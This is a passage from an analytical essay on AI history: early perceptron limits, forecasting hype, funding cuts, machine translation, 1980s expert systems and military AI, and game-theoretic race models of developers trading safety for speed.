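The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs x and y, weights a and b, and threshold t, it outputs 1 when ax + by > t. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold after each mistake.

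Some very easy tasks are beyond such a machine. One is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a is greater than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b is greater than t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b is no greater than t.

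If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b is also greater than t. But inputs 1 and 1 require that a + b not be greater than t, so no weights can meet all the requirements, however long the training lasts.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on (x + y > 0.5) and another that both are on (x + y > 1.5). A final unit outputs 1 when the "at least one" signal is on and the "both" signal is off. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they did not know how to train a network with several layers.

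Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on simple neural networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a standard textbook's statement that funding for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Minsky was hardly neutral, since he led the AI group at MIT and favoured the rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to coded rules. The proofs were nevertheless correct, but many people wrongly took limits on single-layer networks to apply to neural networks in general.

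Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, and they now translate languages. This later success doesn't show that Rosenblatt avoided hype, because nothing his machines could do at the time was evidence that they would translate anything. However, the prediction was hedged with "may eventually".

### Simon's predictions, and who believed them

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of "any work that a man can do".

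Muehlhauser, who tracked down many early forecasts to read them in context, thinks that people often exaggerate Simon's. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face, so he may not have meant that machines would match human intelligence. This defence is not very convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon could therefore have expected machines to match human intelligence and still leave these jobs to people. And the historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes Simon as expecting machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade".

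Other famous examples are weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also described a robot called Shakey as nearly ready to roam the moon by itself, though it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Many experts were less optimistic. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50 years. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which in 2026 looks much better than Simon's forecast. But the survey came late in the boom, and some respondents had probably lowered their expectations by then.

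Some researchers had been sceptical earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1964 Pierce, whose doubts about AI were already known, became chairman of ALPAC, the committee that judged machine translation.

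Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to be sure of. But if he is right, anyone who looked at the time could have found the evidence against the boldest forecasts, so those forecasts were hype and not just unlucky.

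So the wildest expectations seem to have belonged to a fairly small group, but they mattered because the people who held them were influential. Simon, Minsky and their fellow pioneers Allen Newell and John McCarthy founded the three leading American AI laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, and a few military officials decided how much funding those laboratories received.

### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

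Many early programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, with each side's move counted separately, means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need a second and a half. Looking ten moves ahead means examining about 2.8 million billion sequences, which would take the same computer 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time.

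This growth is called combinatorial explosion. It explains why a program could do well on a small puzzle but be useless on a slightly larger one, and why a successful demonstration was poor evidence that a program would work on real problems.

In his 1973 report on British AI, the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill argued that combinatorial explosion would confine many of the field's best methods to toy problems. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised the problem "from the beginning". They had, and they limited it with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising options. A chess program that keeps only the three best-looking moves at each step has 59,049 sequences to examine at a depth of ten. But picking those three moves takes knowledge that is of little help outside chess, and McCarthy did not show that anyone had a general solution.

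According to Haigh, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but attacked the ambition to join them in a single science of machine intelligence. The government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, and restored it only in the 1980s.

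### Why the American money shrank

Most US funding for general AI came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). During the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It funded well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed his colleagues for the funding cuts that followed. He told Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field, that many of them had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They promised DARPA too much in their first proposals and delivered much less. They felt they could not promise less the next time, so they promised more. Moravec said people at DARPA eventually talked about teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

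The rival explanation is a change in the law. The Mansfield Amendment, which most accounts date to 1969, restricted ARPA to supporting research with a direct military mission. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973 and attributes it to worries during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities. Congress would have had those worries even if AI researchers had made modest claims.

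These explanations predict somewhat different cuts. A law against undirected research should have hurt every field that depended on the agency for such research, while anger about exaggeration should have hurt mainly AI. Haigh describes the squeeze as part of a broader change in American support for science, which suggests that the law mattered more. But a cancelled contract at Carnegie Mellon suggests the opposite. DARPA believed that researchers there had promised a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. Their system recognised speech only when the words came in a particular order, and in 1974 the agency ended the contract, which was worth three million dollars a year. The amendment did not require that cut, because voice control for pilots is plainly a military purpose.

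Hype and the agency's new rules probably both contributed to the decline, and each made the other's effects worse. Once researchers had to show that their work would soon be useful to the military, a history of missed promises hurt them much more. But hype alone doesn't easily explain the decline, because the agency was changing its rules for everybody.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the field as a whole never had a winter in the 1970s. He points to the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the decade.

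An AI winter involves a fall in both funding and interest. Haigh's figures make a general fall in interest very hard to believe, but he would need budgets to rule out a fall in funding. Joining a society costs little, and a programmer in another field could subscribe to the bulletin out of curiosity while a laboratory elsewhere was laying people off.

In an interview, he accepted that there had been a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to the podcast network TWiT. Graduates of those places gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so later accounts could easily have treated their bad years as the whole field's. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whose history of AI Muehlhauser cites, thought that the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up despite the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment. Nilsson called the years from about 1975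 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The documented cuts hit different parts of AI at different times. American machine translation lost most of its support after 1966, neural networks after 1969, British AI after 1973, and the elite American laboratories at around the same time. The field as a whole kept growing, and this pattern does not look much like the single trough on Gartner's curve.

### The systems that people used

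Perceptrons and general problem-solving programs remained research projects, so there was no deployment in which to skip a safety step. The five questions therefore apply properly only to machine translation, which had users by 1964. Georgetown's system was running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a laboratory in Italy run by Euratom, the European atomic energy body. The US Air Force used an IBM system at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio to translate Soviet technical documents into English. Hutchins (2014) writes that the quality was disappointing but the output satisfied many people who needed information quickly.

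The Air Force's expectations for its translation system were fairly realistic, though early publicity had helped open the way for the project. In December 1962 its scientific advisers recommended a "limited initial operational capability" of at least 100,000 Russian words a day. The system became fully operational in February 1964 and averaged about 103,000 words a day that summer.

The pressure came from the Cold War and the wish to know what Soviet scientists were doing, not from investors waiting for a launch or a rival racing the Air Force to market. In the rest of AI, ARPA usually funded researchers without asking for specific results, so they had few deadlines. Large claims attracted money in these years, but the money seldom came with a deadline that would tempt people to skip tests.

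The Air Force also kept its main check, the human posteditors who corrected the computer's English before readers received it. Postediting made up 31 per cent of the cost of each translation and was one reason an average document took 109 days. Dropping it would have saved money and time, but the computer made errors like the one in ALPAC's printed samples, where it translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

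The American Institutes for Research measured how much the editing helped. Its researchers gave readers the same Russian documents as unedited machine output, as postedited output and as ordinary human translation. The National Academy of Sciences report gives the readers' losses compared with human translation:

| Text | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
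| Physics, postedited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Editing recovered most of the lost accuracy, but in the earth sciences it barely improved comprehension, so it was far from a complete check.

These results appeared in June 1965, sixteen months after the system became fully operational. ALPAC complained that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of any translation, human or machine. The Air Force should have run the comparison first, and its failure to do so is the closest the period comes to a rushed deployment. But there is no sign that anyone asked for the test beforehand and was overruled to save time. The Air Force seems to have been careless about measuring quality but quite conscientious about editing.

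The harm ALPAC documented was mostly waste. Machine translation with editing cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. Science editors also ranked its translations above the Air Force's in a small sample. A bad translation may have misled an intelligence analyst, but a missing safety step probably wouldn't explain the error, since editors were already in place.

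All this fits the hypothesis that hype in these years mainly damaged funding, because so little was in use, but it fits other explanations about as well. People checked the work of the best-documented system in use, and they may have prevented harm that wider use would otherwise have caused. The system's mistakes were also easy to notice. A reader who finds cages of different fabrics in an article on space biology knows something is wrong and checks the original. If the computer had made as many mistakes in fluent English, the Air Force would have been much more tempted to skip the checking and save the 31 per cent.

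## Expert systems and military AI in the 1980s

By the early 1980s, companies were willing to pay for expert systems, AI programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. The boom ended around 1987 in what most accounts call the second AI winter. During the same period, the US military planned to use AI in battle, and several computer scientists objected that software nobody could test realistically might end up controlling weapons. Their objection was an early version of the argument that hype leads to rushed deployment.

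### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if–then rules, and the inference engine applies the rules to the facts to reach new conclusions. Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders before shipping them, and writes three rules:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
2. If the order has more boards than the cabinet has slots, add an expansion cabinet.
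3. If the order includes an expansion cabinet, add a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet whose four slots are full. Rule 1 adds a controller board. There are now five boards for four slots, so rule 2 adds an expansion cabinet, and rule 3 adds a second power supply. Programmers call this forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward. To find out whether the order needs a second power supply, it finds the rule that could add one, rule 3, and works back through rules 2 and 1 to the disk drive. In both cases the program can list the rules it used, so a user can see how it reached its answer.

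If the company starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 still adds a controller board, and the customer pays for an unnecessary board, cabinet and power supply. A clerk who knew what a controller was for would probably notice the mistake, but the program can only follow its rules. Engineers called such systems brittle because they worked well on the cases their rules covered but became unreliable at or beyond the edge of those cases.

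A programmer who adds an exception to one rule in an expert system has to check whether any other rule depended on the old version. A system with 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs of rules. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but a programmer who changes one rule may not know which of the other 999 it affects. The cost of upkeep can therefore grow much faster than the system, and a company whose products keep changing never finishes the work.

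### XCON

XCON, the most famous expert system of the decade, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold its VAX minicomputers in many combinations of parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the system, originally under the name R1. It reportedly saved Digital $40 million over six years.

XCON soon became difficult to maintain. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), a set of essays mainly about missile defence, mentioned a recent paper that described the program as a "maintenance nightmare", poorly understood, badly structured and hard to change. The software engineer David Parnas suspected that a conventional program would have done the job better, since a VAX consists of well-understood parts that fit together in known ways. He was relying on someone else's account of XCON and disliked rule-based programming in general, but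 he seems to have been right about the upkeep, because by the early 1990s XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

The savings were still real, and a program can pay for itself for years before its owner abandons it. But a company that decided to build an expert system because of Digital's savings was judging by the benefits before Digital had paid most of the costs.

### A billion dollars a year

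Many companies decided to build expert systems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use, and start-ups sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. Shells were a poor business because customers still had to collect the rules, which was the expensive part. Even a system that worked might save little. Senator argues that a program that diagnosed diseases correctly would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

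Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and set aside $850 million for it. Its planners wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Ten years later the project had not met these goals, and it ended in 1992.

### The panel on the "AI winter"

The phrase "AI winter" became public at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale, the moderator, described a worst case five years ahead in which the military's self-driving vehicles would fail to move, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected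 with AI. He said that some people already called this the "AI Winter", and that he did not think it very likely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried and explained how it might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers, so they staffed the groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing. Research money would then dry up, even if the technology only needed more time. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", whereas popular histories often describe pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders.

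Schank had some evidence of inflated expectations. A property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies had told him that an expert system held everything a person knew. When Schank replied that nobody could do that yet, the man said, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Schank also admitted that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and that he had still not done what he promised.

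John McDermott, the developer of XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. The customers he met were cautious, and he often had to suggest more ambitious uses. He thought people who expected too much would learn what the technology could do and carry on. Companies were about to spend a billion dollars in a year on the technology, but when someone in the audience asked McDermott for successful systems other than his own, he named several and admitted he did not know how much most of them were used or what they saved.

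Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among the companies. He also expected government funding to continue, but it lasted only about four more years.

### The collapse of the Lisp machine

Researchers wrote most AI programs in a language called Lisp, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it. In 1987 the market for these Lisp machines collapsed, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year.

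Lisp machines would have been in trouble even if every expert system had worked perfectly, because Sun, Apollo and other companies were selling general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well for much less money. These companies had far more customers, so they could also afford to improve their products faster. Many accounts instead treat the machines' decline as the moment when buyers saw through the hype.

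Software declined much more slowly than the specialised hardware, which supports this explanation. If disappointment with expert systems had been the main cause, the two should have collapsed together. IntelliCorp moved its main product to ordinary personal computers, Carnegie Group lasted until a British firm bought it in 1998, and database companies built rule-processing into their own products. Disappointment explains why many companies abandoned their expert systems in the following years, but it doesn't easily explain why the hardware failed so suddenly.

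### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on a new generation of intelligent machines. The agency chose three military applications to give the research a direction: a self-driving land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help the crew of a combat aircraft, and a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. Each had a series of public milestones. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, planners set many of the technical targets, such as understanding 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, to suit these applications.

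DARPA claimed that methods for mechanising "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" had solidified and were finding wide use. The claim about common sense, at least, was hype, because expert systems failed most obviously where a person would have used common sense. The agency was more careful elsewhere, and wanted to try the technology at a realistic scale because systems that worked in the laboratory might behave differently in the field.

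The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* also put battle management and autonomous vehicles among the uses with the highest military payoff. Two distinguished engineers who contributed to the board's study, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready, according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe. He recommended backing powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. The success of cheap workstations a few years later suggests that this was good advice, but the programme was going ahead anyway, and the two men's doubts stayed deep inside the report.

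Fear of Japan persuaded Congress more than any technical argument did. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems whose research DARPA had long funded, warned in a 1983 book written with Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. A senior congressional staff member told Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, that the agency seemed indifferent to the threat and should ask for much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

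Cooper and his colleagues had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, but they used the threat of Japanese competition anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he admitted doing so "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. This is unusually direct evidence that officials promoted a race they did not believe in. Promoting it helped them get money, which is the first step in the argument that hype leads to rushed deployment, but the later steps do not follow from it.

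### Two warnings about untested software

Besides the three applications, the critics worried about DARPA's statement that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. President Reagan had called for such a defence in March 1983, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", became a separate programme to develop it.

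In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman responded to DARPA's plan on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation of computer scientists concerned about nuclear war. They argued that an AI system, like any other program, may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate, so they opposed letting AI make decisions when a mistake could be devastating.

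DARPA cited a computer-controlled radar that had to follow enemy aircraft during a recent war. The aircraft approached in groups of four, then suddenly flew off in four directions, and the radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it lost them all. Programmers at home took several days to write and test a fix and have it flown to the front. DARPA expected expert systems to help because people could change their rules quickly. But somebody would still have to see the new tactic before writing a rule for it, so the first four aircraft would probably escape as before. A radar crew can learn from that loss, but there might be no second chance in a large nuclear attack.

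Parnas developed the software side of this objection in much more detail. He had worked on software for military aircraft for eight years and did not oppose weapons research in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing and submitted eight short essays explaining why he thought nobody could trust the software.

He began with a difference between software and most other engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and infer what happens in between. A program can work correctly in one situation and fail completely in another that differs by a single digit, and testing every situation is usually impossible. A program that depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and checking a million of them a second would take about 36 years.

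Parnas wrote that programmers get by through trial and error. A company releases software when its testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users report the remaining errors. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

In missile defence, the enemy would choose the missiles and decoys, and might change them on the day. Some of the defence's computers and communication links would be destroyed or jammed, and nobody could predict which. The software would be larger than any before it and would have to meet strict deadlines. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war, and there would be no time to repair it during the war. Parnas knew of no large program that had gone into service without extensive realistic testing.

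He did not expect AI to help. Developers of expert systems add a rule whenever they find a case the old rules don't cover, and he thought this made the programs' failures especially hard to predict. The method also needs experts to supply the rules, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. In December he told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, New York Times).

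### The defenders' replies

The panel Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions that month. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that software was the programme's most important problem, but judged that engineers could solve it with technology available within several years. They would have to stop designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards. The group preferred a defence made of loosely connected parts, each able to fight with little central coordination. Engineers could then test a small part and infer how the whole would perform.

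This was a serious answer to the objection about testing, but it depended on the parts failing independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 warheads have to pass through three layers of defence, each of which stops 80 per cent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 40 warheads get through, but if all three run software with the same mistake and the enemy happens to trigger it, all 5,000 could. A test of one part would not reveal the mistake unless the testers thought of the same trick as the enemy.

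The two sides also judged the software by different standards. Parnas judged it by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Eastport group, which did not expect early deployments to be near-perfect, thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A defence that let 500 of 5,000 warheads through might achieve this, although it would leave many cities in ruins. Parnas's case was strong against the defence Reagan had promised but weaker against this more limited system.

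*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was more combative. It argued that no law of computer science rules out reliable programs of any size, and that nobody could call the SDI software impossible before anyone had decided what it had to do. It said engineers could test the software in simulations harsher than a real attack and prove parts of it correct mathematically. The draft also cited AT&T's electronic telephone switching, whose program of about 10 million instructions worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

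Parnas claimed that nobody would have good grounds for confidence before the first battle. The draft was right that he had not proved the task impossible, but the telephone example does little to answer his claim. AT&T knew what telephone calls were like, had no opponent trying to confuse its program, and could send engineers to fix it. Simulations are useful, but they contain only the tricks their programmers have thought of.

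### What became of the programme

Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the agency had still spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing by 1993, much of it on faster computers. Neither the self-driving vehicle nor the pilot's associate reached the armed forces as a working product.

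During the Gulf War of 1990–91, American planners used a logistics program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) to schedule the movement of troops and supplies. It reportedly saved enough to repay everything DARPA had ever invested in AI, though that estimate is hard to check because it depends on what the same operation would have cost without DART. Even critics of DARPA's AI programme had little reason to fear such a system, because people could inspect a transport plan before acting on it and change it when a ship was late.

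### The five questions

Expectations clearly exceeded the evidence in parts of both booms. Companies invested heavily based on XCON and a few less well-documented systems, and DARPA claimed progress on common-sense reasoning that nobody had demonstrated. But John McDermott's customers were cautious, and some of DARPA's own advisers had doubts.

Pressure for speed had several sources. Company executives wanted results from their new AI groups, Congress wanted an answer to Japan, and DARPA's managers had milestones to meet. The military programmes were also a response to the Cold War, which would have made faster computers and missile defences attractive even without exaggerated claims about AI.

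No record of the expert systems boom or the military AI boom shows a developer skipping a safety step to save time. Parnas thought missile-defence software needed a realistic test but argued that nobody could ever run one, so a longer schedule would not have helped. If a president had fielded the system anyway, the mistake would have been relying on it at all, rather than deploying it too soon.

The documented harm was therefore mostly financial, as in the 1960s. Companies paid for expert systems they later abandoned, and researchers lost their funding. An error by XCON could send a customer the wrong parts, which was annoying but easy to correct. Senator fears that today's AI companies may release systems without understanding the risks because they see a great advantage in being first. He describes nothing comparable among the sellers of expert systems.

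Critics most feared autonomous attack vehicles and a largely automatic missile defence in space, but the United States fielded neither in these years. The vehicle could not do the job, and DARPA lost patience with AI. The missile defence needed sensors and weapons that were still at the research stage, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles it was meant to stop, ceased to exist in 1991. The critics may have made politicians more cautious, but these other reasons are probably enough to explain the outcome. The absence of an accident is not evidence that the software was safe, since nobody ever had to depend on it.

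## Race models and the evidence from protein research

The AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s put so few systems into use that they offer little evidence on whether pressure makes developers skip tests. Some researchers instead build race models to work out how much care a sensible competitor would take. Others study fields where many people hurried and the quality of their work could be measured afterwards. The best measurements come from studies of biologists racing to publish the shapes of proteins. Like software developers, these biologists have to decide when to stop checking their work, although they do not deploy anything.

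### A race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

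A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called "enmity", is how much less it values that success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score. That point seldom decides the race if capabilities run from 0 to 10, but it outweighs any difference in skill if they run from 0 to 0.5.

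The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε. A team whose capability is x beats its n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to μ. The average slope is therefore 1/μ, and the extra score adds ε/μ to the team's chance of winning.
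2. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), because the rival's AI also works with probability s. The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

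When μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level s of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. With two teams, lowering e to 0.5 gives s = 1 and reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

The two bitter rivals gain nothing from the risk they take. If both chose total safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each still wins half the time, but the winner's AI works only half the time, so each expects 0.25. Neither can improve its payoff by being careful alone, because a team that chose total safety while its rival stayed at a safety level of 0.5 would win only one race in eight and expect a payoff of 0.125.

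The teams stop cutting precautions before they reach zero because the gain from winning depends on s. As everyone gets more careless, winning becomes less valuable because the prize is more likely to end in disaster for the winner. In a race that takes time, Armstrong and colleagues expect each team to reduce its precautions a little in response to the others until they all reach the level where further cuts aren't worthwhile. Fernández Domingos and Han's players did something similar when they answered an Unsafe move with another.

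### What the teams know about one another

In this model, better information mostly makes a race less safe, even though a team that knew it was far ahead could relax.

Suppose first that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams can be careful, but weak teams take risks because they would otherwise have little chance of winning. Disaster becomes likely when every team happens to be weak, because the winner must then be a team that took risks.

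If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. The second team's AI would then work with a probability just below s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team therefore has no incentive to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead takes only 0.3 of the possible precautions.

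Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Public information is sometimes less safe than private information, but it can be safer when capability and enmity are both low.

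Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent, but with μ = 4 it lowers it slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. The risk can fall because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

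In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance about their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. AI companies now compare their products on public tests, which brings them somewhat closer to the public-information case, where a narrow lead is dangerous. But these tests measure only existing systems, so a company may still know little about what its rivals will finish next.

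### Where hype enters the model

Believing that AI will be enormously valuable does not by itself make these teams less careful. If every payoff were ten times larger, both the gain and the loss from cutting safety would be ten times larger too, so s would stay the same.

Hype has to change something else in the formula. It can draw in more teams, which raises n. It can also change how the three outcomes compare. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Some invented values for two teams with μ = 1 illustrate this:

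- A win is worth 100, a rival's win 50 and a disaster 0. Enmity is 0.5, and both teams choose total safety.
- The teams hear that the market has room for only one company, so a rival's win is now worth 0. Enmity is 1, and safety falls to 0.5.
- They also come to believe that a disaster would ruin them, and value it at −100. Enmity falls back to 100/200, or 0.5, and they return to total safety.

So teams in the model are less careful when they believe the winner takes everything, and more careful when they believe the technology is dangerous. A company may well believe both, and the model cannot predict which belief will influence its managers more.

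Teams respond to the race they think they are in. If two teams each wrongly believe they have four rivals, both choose 0.2 instead of 0.5, and their mistake does as much damage as three more competitors would.

The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that each point of safety reduces speed by exactly one point and that one finished AI decides everything. It includes no regulators or customers who could refuse an unsafe product. It may also understate the risk in one respect, because it assumes the teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause. A company whose product hurts other people may lose much less than those people do, and would have even less reason to be careful.

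Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries or merging projects, which would reduce either enmity or the number of competitors. They also suggest steering research towards methods in which recklessness brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities might help too, but they acknowledge that it makes trust harder to build.

### Deciding when to stop testing

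Most developers face a more ordinary decision, which is whether to test for another month. A small example can represent it. A developer tests a product for T months. Rivals may launch first at a rate h a month, so the chance that none has done so after T months is exp(−hT). Testing removes faults at a rate k, so the share removed is 1 − exp(−kT), and the product is worth that share of what a faultless one would earn. If a rival gets there first, the developer earns nothing. It therefore chooses T to maximise

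exp(−hT)(1 − exp(−kT)).

With k = 0.5, the first month of testing removes 39 per cent of the faults and the second only 24 per cent, because the easy ones are found first. The risk of a rival launching does not decline in the same way, so at some point another month of testing is no longer worth that risk.

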